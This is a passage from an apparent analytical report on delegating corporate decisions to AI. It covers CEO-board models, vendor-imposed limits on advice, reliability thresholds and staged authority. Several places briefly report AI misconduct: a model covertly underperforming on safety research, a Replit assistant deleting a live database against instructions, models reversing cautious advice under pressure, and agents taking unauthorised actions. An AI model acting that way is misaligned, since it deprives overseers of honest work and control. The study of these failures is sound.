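| Coworker only (κ = 0.2) | 3.3% | 28% | 14% | 99.9 |
| Tool only (α = 1.5) | 3.0% | 38% | 13% | 108.9 |
| Both | 2.7% | 23% | 8% | 108.6 |

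The coworker reduces the firm's value because weak chief executives keep their jobs more often. The chief executive doesn't gain either, since her lower pay exactly offsets her greater job security. She never uses the coworker's answers, because the friendlier board persuades her to ask the directors instead, so the firm loses value just from the coworker being available to her.

The tool also leads to lower pay and a friendlier board, because a chief executive needs a smaller bonus to make an effort when she succeeds more often. But the firm gains far more from her better decisions than it loses from keeping weak executives. The example uses illustrative values, not estimates for real companies, but in it the coworker has a large effect on dismissals and barely changes the firm's value.

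The distinction between tool and coworker matters only because people can hide what they know. Ferreira and Li note in an earlier version of the paper that if everyone could observe x and z, AI would simply raise the chief executive's knowledge to the larger of αz and √κ.

### When the board has AI too

Giving the directors the same AI coworker changes nothing in the model, because they already solve problems better than the AI does. AI that makes them better advisers helps, since the chief executive then gains more by confiding in them. But it has to improve their advice by more than it improves her private AI coworker's. If it raises the success rates of both by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same but her bonus falls. She then has less reason to ask the directors for advice, and they still have to become friendlier.

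A board that gives better advice has less reason to replace a weak chief executive, because it can make up for her failures. In the example with only the coworker, replacing the chief executive stops being worthwhile once the board's advice succeeds in more than about 71% of cases. Better advice would then help the firm without restoring the board's independence.

In Ferreira and Li's analysis, AI that helps the board discover problems without relying on the executive has no effect, because the shareholders have already given her enough incentive to disclose them. They acknowledge that it would help if the board could prove that she had hidden something and write penalties for that into her contract. They leave this possibility out because they doubt that a contract could describe such problems in advance.

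### How well the model fits real boards

In the model, the directors know about a deal only if the chief executive tells them. She could hardly hide a $12 billion purchase, which needs the board's approval, but she could hide that a machine produced the valuation or that she doubted it. The model therefore fits the months before the vote better than the vote itself.

It also assumes that only chief executives who have failed ask for help. In real companies, capable executives routinely consult directors, so asking is much weaker evidence of failure. A board could strengthen this habit by treating early questions as a sign of good judgement.

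The result also depends on a limit on severance pay. Without one, shareholders could compensate a dismissed chief executive and appoint a fully independent board whenever the gain from replacing weak executives was large enough. Ferreira and Li defend the limit by noting that American tax law heavily penalises payments above about three times base salary.

The assumption that the board gives better advice than the AI is the most likely to become outdated. If the AI's advice becomes better than the board's, the chief executive stops asking for help altogether. The AI's advice may already be better on questions such as how fast demand for batteries will grow, given how well machines now forecast. It is less likely to be better on questions such as which of the company's own managers could run the competitor's factories.

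The chief executive uses AI in private, and the company can't stop her. It could give her an official system whose records the directors can read, but she could still ask the same question on her own phone. She might also avoid the official system because consulting it would reveal as much as asking the board.

Nobody has yet tested the model's main predictions, that chief executives' use of AI leads to less independent boards, fewer dismissals and lower pay. They would be hard to test, because companies whose chief executives use AI heavily probably use it elsewhere too. The model's most useful lesson for a board is that AI can weaken the board's control even if nobody follows the AI's advice.

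### The vendor's share of authority

A machine's aims come largely from the vendor that trained it. *Behavioural feasible set*, by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements, examines how much this limits the advice a customer can get. The customer writes the model's standing instructions, and the user asks the questions. Both can influence its recommendations, but only within the range the vendor's training allows. Park calls this range the behavioural feasible set.

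Park's test used 20 business dilemmas about matters such as safety, honesty and privacy. Each had a cautious option and one that served profit or convenience. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production to find the source or keep producing. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding profits, looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen the less cautious option.

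One of the models was a small version of Meta's Llama, which he tested before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect its developer's values. He counted a reversal when a model that had usually chosen the cautious option stopped doing so in most of its answers.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it started out cautious | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before that training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
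| Llama after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama versions share the same design, so the difference between them shows that the later training made the model more cautious and harder to sway. Vendors also differed in dilemmas about the welfare of outsiders, such as a supplier's workers, where GPT reversed its advice in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Neither reversed its advice in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

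Park also calculated how far a model's behaviour has to move before its usual recommendation changes. Suppose it picks the cautious option 90% of the time. To change its usual advice, the customer must bring it at least to an even split. For each option, Park divides the new share by the old one and takes the natural logarithm. He then averages the results, weighting each option by its new share:

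½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The distance is 1.61 nats for a model that starts at 99% and 2.76 nats for one that starts at 99.9%. On a geometric average, an evenly split model's answers are about 1.7 times as likely as they would have been under the old habit if it started at 90%, 5 times if it started at 99%, and 16 times if it started at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the less cautious answer ten times rarer.

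These thresholds measure how far the model has to move, but nobody outside the vendor knows how far its training allows it to move. In the Llama dilemmas, reversals were rarer where the starting preference was stronger, though each group contained only a few dilemmas. The commercial models fit this pattern less well. GPT chose the cautious option every time in all 20 dilemmas under neutral wording, yet it reversed its advice in 8 of them under at least one kind of pressure. A customer therefore can't tell from a model's usual answer how easily pressure would change it.

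In a second test, both versions of Llama ranked the interests of shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and the environment in eight business decisions, including how to combine two companies after an acquisition. Before the later training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Overall, the rankings were about as lopsided as before.

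This matters for the manufacturer, whose directors disagree about what the purchase is for. If they ask a model which factories to close first, its answer may settle part of that dispute without anyone noticing. Park suggests that organisations may even prefer to delegate their most contested decisions, because using a model with fixed leanings lets managers avoid an argument. This is speculative, but it is a plausible way for a vendor to gain influence it never sought.

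### The case for an adviser that holds firm

Vendors set limits partly to stop their models from giving harmful advice, and Park's dilemmas show why customers might want them to. He based the dilemmas on real cases, including the Boeing 737 MAX, General Motors' faulty ignition switches and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. In one dilemma, tests reveal a rare but potentially serious fault in a product, and the company can launch on schedule or delay for three months. A model that recommends a delay, then drops the advice because shareholders are impatient, is sycophantic and close to useless as a safeguard.

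The pressure Park applied rarely gave the model a good reason to change its advice. For example, a product doesn't become safer because competitors have ignored a safety problem. Refusing to reverse may therefore reflect sound judgement as much as a limit set by the vendor. Claude's only reversal also suggests this, because it came on a question where cost is a much better reason to change the advice than it is to ship a dangerous product. Claude always advised converting long-term contractors into employees with benefits, until the company faced bankruptcy within months, and then it never did.

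The test also used small models and let them answer only with a single letter. A larger model that could ask questions or propose a third option, such as converting the contractors in stages, might respond more sensibly to a company's circumstances.

But the same limits can block advice that a company has good reason to want. In Park's hypothetical example, the law requires an organisation to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but its model cannot endorse the result because it was trained against discrimination. The organisation would have to accept the limit, change vendors or leave the model out of the decision. A company could find such limits early by testing a model on its own past dilemmas before buying it, and repeating the test whenever the vendor updates the model. It could also train an openly available model itself, though it would then be responsible for the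 model's limits.

When a model openly refuses a task, the directors know to look elsewhere, but a model can also hold back without telling anyone. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and linked this to the model's ethical doubts. If a model did the same while valuing a competitor, the board might reject a sound purchase because it mistook a poor analysis for the model's best work. The company would have some chance of noticing if its own staff or another vendor's model repeated the most important parts of the analysis.

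## How reliable a machine must be before it decides

A machine can pursue exactly what its owners want and still make terrible mistakes. The third premise is that machines are reliable enough to decide and that someone can show they are. How reliable they must be depends on how much damage their mistakes would do and how well the people now in charge would decide instead.

### Matching the human

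The simplest standard is that the machine should do no worse than the person it replaces. Suppose a wrong decision costs the same amount, c, whoever makes it. The person errs with probability h and the machine with probability a, and using the machine saves s in time and money. The expected loss is hc with the person and ac − s with the machine, so the machine is better if

a < h + s/c

Because a machine saves time and money, it can err slightly more often than a person and still be worth using. If a mistaken refund might cost a shop $200 and the machine saves $10 of a clerk's time on each decision, the machine can be wrong up to five percentage points more often. If a board's mistake costs $100 million and the machine saves $1 million in fees and executives' time, it can be wrong only one percentage point more often. Saving time is therefore a poor reason to automate high-level decisions,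 although it is a good reason to automate refunds.

### A rare and very large mistake

The rule fails when the machine's mistakes differ in kind from the person's. Suppose a company's executives get 30% of major decisions wrong, at $100 million each, for an expected loss of $30 million per decision. A machine gets only 10% wrong at the same cost, for an expected loss of $10 million. But on each decision there is also a chance, q, that it makes a mistake costing $20 billion. The machine is better only if

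$10 million + q × $20 billion < $30 million

This requires q to be below 0.1%, or one decision in a thousand. If q were 0.5%, the machine would be right far more often than the executives, yet its expected loss would be $110 million per decision. It would also have a 78% chance of making its first 50 decisions without the very large mistake, which makes q hard to measure.

The example favors the executives by assuming that they never make a $20 billion mistake. The Royal Bank of Scotland led the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 and needed a government rescue a year later. If executives also risk such a disaster, the machine's chance of one can be up to 0.1 percentage points higher than theirs. But the executives could also keep the decision and take the machine's advice. If that cut their ordinary errors from 30% to 20%, the threshold would fall to 0.05%.

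*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates how often an AI agent breaks rules from how much harm it does when it breaks them. The paper cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against its instructions. It multiplies frequency by severity to measure risk, but leaves this measure out of its overall reliability score, because an average could make an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the rest look reliable.

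Their risk measure has a similar weakness. It counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, while in the company's example the very large mistake costs 200 times as much as an ordinary one. Under this measure, an agent that commits severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 out of 1, and an agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, even though the first agent may be more dangerous.

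Rabanser and colleagues also tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Their overall score covers consistency, robustness and predictability, so it is not a direct estimate of q, and newer models may do better. But the finding is a reason not to infer a low q from good average results.

### Reversibility, deadlines and survival

In the example, q must be below $20 million divided by the largest possible loss. An institution can therefore relax the requirement by making mistakes easier to undo. If the company bought the competitor's shares in ten stages and could stop after the first, the largest loss might fall to $2 billion, and q could be as high as 1%. A cap on what the machine may spend would have the same effect. But stages help only if the company notices the mistake early, and the results of high-level decisions usually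 appear late. It would also be hard to merge the two companies in stages.

Time pressure favours the machine, because a slow human decision can be costly. Suppose a rival may buy the competitor before the board finishes its work, and this risk adds $40 million to the executives' expected loss, bringing it to $70 million. Then q can be as high as 0.3%. But if the company could pay the seller $5 million for two more weeks, the executives' expected loss would be only $35 million and the threshold 0.125%. Sellers often set deadlines as a bargaining tactic, so a board should find out what extra time would cost before it accepts a less reliable machine. A real crisis may also raise q itself, because the machine then faces conditions unlike those in its tests.

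Expected value is the wrong guide when the institution could not survive the loss. Suppose a company makes five major decisions a year and losing $20 billion would destroy it. If q, the chance that a decision by the machine causes that loss, is 0.1%, the executives and the machine have the same expected loss, $30 million per decision. The executives' mistakes cost an average of $150 million a year, which a large company can pay out of its profits. The machine's ordinary mistakes cost only $50 million a year, but over 40 years there is an 18% chance that it destroys the company (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). If the board will accept only a 1% chance of ruin over that period, q must be below about 0.005%, or one decision in 20,000.

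Some shareholders might still prefer to go by expected value. An investor with small stakes in 500 companies loses little when one of them fails, unless they all rely on the same machine and fail together. Employees and lenders usually can't spread their risk so widely, and a country can't spread the risk of military failure because it has only one army.

### Three standards and their defenders

People who would accept a machine that is merely as good as a human emphasise the harm done by waiting. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared policies for self-driving cars. In most of the scenarios they modelled, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Waiting could harm the company too, because if q is zero, every decision it leaves to the executives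 costs it an extra $20 million. But a crash rarely kills more than a few people, and engineers can use what they learn from it to improve the other cars, whereas a company can't learn much from a purchase that bankrupts it.

Others want the machine to be much better than the human. In a survey of about 500 people, published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate the two equally. If the company required the machine to be five times as good as its executives, the machine's expected loss could be at most $6 million. The machine would fail this standard even if q were zero, because its ordinary mistakes alone cost $10 million. If it had to be only twice as good as the executives, q could be at most 0.025%.

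Such a margin makes most sense as protection against misjudging the machine, so it should shrink as evidence accumulates. A company that insists on a fivefold margin forever is accepting avoidable errors because it prefers human decision-makers. It may have good reasons for that preference that have little to do with reliability, such as wanting someone to blame.

An absolute ceiling limits the chance of disaster regardless of how well people perform. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good average performance cannot make up for poor safety. Safety regulators have used such ceilings for decades.

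### Targets for aircraft, factories and reactors

The best-known target is that a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, sets this target for makers of large aircraft and allows less serious failures to occur more often.

| Type of failure | Typical effects | Highest average chance per flight hour |
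|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each limit is a hundredth of the one before. If a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 200, the limits allow the same expected number of deaths from each, so to that extent they fit the expected-value rule. But the FAA adds a requirement that doesn't depend on expected value. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

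British regulators laid the basis for the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed roughly a tenth of these on the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each way of failing, not to the whole aircraft. It also began as a comparison with the past record, so absolute and comparative standards are less distinct than they seem.

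Factories use IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
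| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

High-level decisions are rare, so the middle column is the closer match. The company's original threshold of 0.1% falls on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The limit for a company that could not survive the loss, one in 20,000, falls within SIL 4. The comparison is loose, because the middle column gives the chance that a safety system fails to act, while q is the chance that a machine itself causes the disaster.

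Chemical plant designers are supposed to avoid relying on a SIL 4 system where they reasonably can, because that level of reliability is hard to achieve and maintain. They should consider making the plant inherently safer or adding other layers of protection. Similarly, a company could make sure that no single decision can destroy it.

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, says the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit is one in two million. When a plant requests a change that would noticeably raise its risk, the NRC also expects the total chance of damage to the reactor core to stay below about one in 10,000 a year. A hundred reactors at that level would average one damaged core per century.

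### Choices without an agreed right answer

These figures don't transfer directly to high-level decisions. A company that makes five such decisions a year would need 200 million years to make a billion. Even the industries with the strictest targets have no numerical target for the quality of their management. The FAA intends its numbers only for "statistically controllable" hazards, and the NRC acknowledges that nobody can yet explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk.

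A reliability target also needs a definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with such a definition, stated operating conditions and evidence. If one director wants growth and another wants less debt, they may never agree on whether a purchase was a mistake. The error rates of 30% and 10% in the example depend on directors agreeing about what counts as a mistake, and real boards often don't agree.

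But people who disagree about the best decision can often agree about the worst ones. Both directors would object if the machine bid more than the company could borrow, broke the law or relied on accounts it had invented. A company can list such disasters and limit how often they may happen, even if it can't define an error rate for ordinary decisions. The list should include faults in how the machine reached its decision as well as bad results, since a sound purchase may fail in a recession. Pan and colleagues likewise count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. By that standard, a machine that relied on invented accounts would fail even if the purchase made money.

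The aviation rule against single failures is easier for a company to apply than the aviation numbers, because it doesn't require estimating any probabilities. The company could refuse to make any commitment that might ruin it based on the machine's judgment alone, and have outside accountants check the competitor's debts. If the machine and the accountants each miss a ruinous flaw in one case out of 100, and do so independently, both will miss it in one case out of 10,000. If both rely on the same false documents, the chance that both miss it could be close to one in 100.

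A machine can also be more reliable by deciding less often. Pan and colleagues count a system as successful when it recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the matter to a person. Suppose q is 0.5%, but the machine refers a fifth of all decisions to the executives, including nine-tenths of those it would have got ruinously wrong. The chance of ruin falls to 0.05%. In millions of dollars, the expected loss is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 30) + (0.0005 × 20,000) = 24, compared with the executives' 30. This works only if the machine can tell which decisions it is likely to get badly wrong, and if the executives handle those safely.

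The most defensible standard requires the machine to do at least as well as the executives would with its advice, and to keep its chance of ruining the institution below a fixed ceiling. But if the executives would ruin a company in 1% of decisions and the machine in only 0.1%, a ceiling of 0.005% would perversely exclude the machine and leave the executives in charge. In that case, the company should limit how much either can commit.

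### The lower bar for an adviser

If the machine only recommends, a ruinous mistake does harm only if the board fails to stop it. If the board stops a share d of the ruinous recommendations, and nothing else in the example changes, q can be as high as 0.1%/(1 − d).

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that a plant operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best. A board that stopped ruinous recommendations as reliably could use an adviser with a q of 1%, or even 10%. But in the puzzle experiment, participants with 30 seconds per question corrected only 6.2% of the chatbot's errors. If a board did no better, the highest acceptable q would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.107%. A ruinous bid is probably easier to spot than a wrong answer to a puzzle, but a hurried review adds little protection.

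A machine that only advises must also be more reliable when an institution comes to depend on its advice. An alarm in a chemical plant is a kind of adviser, because it alerts an operator who then has to act. HSE doesn't normally treat alarms as safety systems. But if a plant counts on an alarm and its operator to reduce a risk more than tenfold, HSE expects them together to meet SIL 1 or SIL 2. Similarly, a company that lays off its own analysts because the machine checks for hidden debts should hold the machine to a higher standard.

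An adviser can also fail by leaving something out. If the machine is the only reader of the competitor's 40,000 contracts and overlooks one that would bankrupt the buyer, the board's right to refuse the purchase offers no protection, because the directors don't know about the danger. To read those contracts, the machine has to be as reliable as if it were making the decision itself.

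## How reliability can be shown when decisions are rare

In the acquisitions example, a machine that decided alone would have to limit $20 billion mistakes to at most 0.1% of its decisions. Before handing over the decision, the company would want evidence that the machine stays within that limit. A company makes too few large decisions to get this evidence by letting the machine decide many times and counting the mistakes.

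### The rule of three

Suppose a machine makes n decisions without a ruinous mistake. If it has the same chance q of such a mistake each time, the probability of a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of q that would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

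To show that q is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 decisions without a disaster. At ten a year, that takes 300 years. One disaster along the way raises the number to about 4,700. A company that couldn't survive the loss needs q to be below one in 20,000, and showing that would take 60,000 decisions without a disaster.

Lowering the standard of proof doesn't help much. A company that ruled out only values of q that would make a clean record less than 50% likely would still need 693 clean decisions, which would take 69 years. After ten years and 100 clean decisions, it could be 95% confident only that q is below 3%, even if the true rate were zero. If q were 3%, ruinous mistakes would cost an average of $600 million per decision.

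Aircraft engineers faced this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't save enough time, because each repair leaves rarer faults that take longer to find. The two NASA researchers extended the trends from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Reaching the target in that program would take 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

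Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test cases quickly. A program that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could in theory meet the same target after 16 days of testing. A machine that decides on acquisitions could work through 3,000 invented takeovers in a day or so, but they point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. For a takeover, that can take years, and the directors may still disagree at the end, so the company has very few marked answers even though it has plenty of computing time.

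Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finding that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and argues that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. But he accepts that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case.

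No human executive could pass this test either. Someone who made ten major decisions a year for 30 years without a disaster would have shown only that their disaster rate was below 1%. It would be unfair to reject an AI for lacking this proof, since nobody has ever asked a chief executive for it.

There is more evidence about executives than any one career contains. People have run thousands of companies, so researchers can count how many large acquisitions ended in ruin, and the next chief executive will probably fail in familiar ways. Companies could also pool their records of AI decisions. If 300 companies each gave the same model ten decisions a year, they would produce 3,000 annually, though they would have to share the results and wait years for them. If all 300 made acquisitions during the same boom, the 3,000 decisions would also be much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

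### Repeating the same task

A company can test some parts of reliability without waiting for a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues divided it into four:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with faults and changes of wording;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

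The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 general research tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent works for an airline and handles requests such as refunds and booking changes. Every model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agents' tools fail at random.

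The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The score therefore measures how repeatable the results are, regardless of whether they are good.

Consistency was low across all the models. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly solve a task at least once in five tries, but it has only a 33% chance of solving it all five times. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to approach a task. Most models performed well when tools broke, but many gave worse results when the researchers merely rephrased a request.

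Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. But on GAIA, newer models were generally no better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some were worse. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. The GAIA result weakens the proposal that a machine should refer its doubtful decisions to executives. Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

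The study covers a narrow range of work, uses one software set-up for each benchmark, and relies on a language model to judge safety violations. Earlier researchers had also found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and the agents' accuracy and calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues left those out. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026. Its results on tasks governed by a policy, such as airline refunds, may not carry over to decisions that have no rulebook, such as whether to buy a competitor.

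The method is more useful to a board than the scores, because testing consistency doesn't require knowing the right answer. The company's staff could give the machine the same acquisition file 100 times, reordering the documents and rewording the question each time. If it recommends buying 70 times and refusing 30 times, at least 30 of its answers are wrong, whichever choice is better. The board would learn less from 100 identical answers, since a machine can make the same mistake every time.

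### Longer tasks and paid work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how success declines as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check.

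*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the leading model of late 2025 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models have since far surpassed it. METR fits a logistic curve to such results, and extending the curve through those two points would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The curve can't be trusted that far. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because, it explains, measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty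 tasks could distort the result.

Even estimates of 50% time horizons are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

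Performance on tidy tasks may also overstate performance at work. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam analysed internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and put the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. METR also asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, a task that depends on judgement. The staff found none of the designs good enough, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before.

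*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often people judge an agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

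That is rapid progress for thirteen months, and a company would be wrong to reject an AI system because of last year's score. But the best agent still fell short of the professional in nearly three projects out of five. Failures in freelance work can also be corrected, because a client can send back a poor design. Neither the index nor METR's horizons measure how often an AI system would make a mistake that ruins its owner.

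### Getting more evidence from few decisions

One alternative to waiting 300 years for a track record is back-testing, which means giving the AI past decisions with only the information available at the time. Staff could assemble the files on 3,000 old acquisitions, ask the AI for a verdict on each, and compare the verdicts with what happened.

Testing a model on past deals can overstate its reliability because its training text may include the outcomes. That text contains many articles about the Royal Bank of Scotland's purchase of ABN AMRO, so when the model advises against that deal it may be drawing on reports of the bank's collapse. The most ruinous deals tend to be the most famous, so the test is least trustworthy for the mistakes that matter most. Changing the names may not help if the price and year are enough to identify the deal. Staff could use only deals made after the model's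 training ended, but there will be few of them and the results of most won't be known yet.

Running the machine in parallel with the board avoids the memory problem because, as in the forecasting tournaments, nobody knows the outcome yet. The machine receives the same papers as the board and records its decision beforehand, but has no power to carry it out. This is the most trustworthy test available, but the slowest, because the company still faces only ten decisions a year. It also can't show how a purchase would have turned out if the machine chose it but the board refused. And sellers negotiating with human directors behave differently from sellers who know that software sets the bid and have studied how to fool it.

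Parallel running is better at showing that an AI system is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. If 1% of the system's proposals would be ruinous, there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear in 100 decisions. The directors may not need to wait for the outcome to recognise a ruinous proposal, since they would immediately notice a bid larger than the company could finance.

A third approach is to split the large decision into small, frequent ones. Valuing the competitor may require the machine to read 40,000 contracts, forecast sales for 60 products and estimate the cost of closing six factories. Staff can check a sample of the contracts within days and compare the forecasts with actual sales every quarter, so the company soon has thousands of results.

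Reliable parts don't guarantee a reliable decision, though. If a valuation depends on 50 steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, all 50 will be right about 95% of the time, provided the errors are independent. They often won't be, because one wrong assumption about battery prices would spoil every sales forecast. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates would give the wrong result. They also cite a study of agents that pass work down a hierarchy. In some arrangements, adding layers led to more unauthorised actions even as the agents completed more of the work. The choice to buy at all most needs testing, but it doesn't break down into smaller decisions that are made often.

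Stress tests expose the AI to conditions that rarely occur. Staff could give it forged accounts, double the interest rate halfway through a negotiation, or withhold the one contract that would bankrupt the buyer. They can run thousands of such cases, and they know the right response because they created the problem. If the AI accepts the forged accounts, the company discovers the failure at almost no cost.

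A pass is harder to interpret. If the machine misses 2% of forged accounts, the company must also know how often sellers forge them to estimate the danger. If one seller in 100 does, the machine's misses would cause a bad purchase in about one decision in 5,000. If one in ten does, the rate would be one in 500, which is over the 0.1% limit. Nobody knows how often most rare conditions occur, and testers can only plant the faults they think of.

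### Authority in stages

Institutions can also give an AI a little authority first and add more as its record grows. Utah began such a trial on 5 October 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). An AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the AI issues them, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

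By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%, and 500 would show that it is below 0.6%. Those limits would be alarming for heart surgery but are easier to accept for acne creams, because the short list restricts the harm any one mistake can do.

A company could use the same logic to decide how much its machine may risk. In the acquisitions example, the machine's better record on ordinary mistakes was worth $20 million per decision, so q had to be below $20 million divided by the largest possible loss. The table shows the largest loss the company could allow after a given number of clean decisions.

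| Clean decisions | Time at ten a year | q is below (95% confidence) | Largest loss the company could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 years | 10% | $200 million |
| 100 | 10 years | 3% | about $670 million |
| 500 | 50 years | 0.6% | about $3.3 billion |
| 3,000 | 300 years | 0.1% | $20 billion |

The real caps should be lower, since the machine's advantage would be worth less on smaller deals. The calculation also holds only if small decisions are a fair test of large ones. A machine could buy thirty small suppliers without trouble and still misjudge a $12 billion merger, which involves regulators, unions and lenders that the small purchases did not. Each time the company raises the cap, it relies on a record of easier decisions.

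Even so, staged authority is the most defensible of these methods for a company that wants to delegate, because it limits the damage while the evidence is still weak. If the company made ten decisions a year, the board would keep making the largest ones for generations under this method.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns gradual authority into a formula. An institution combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established process that it has already validated:

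decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

The weight α is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI would bid $12.6 billion for the competitor and the company's usual process would bid $11.8 billion, an α of 0.25 gives a bid of $12 billion.

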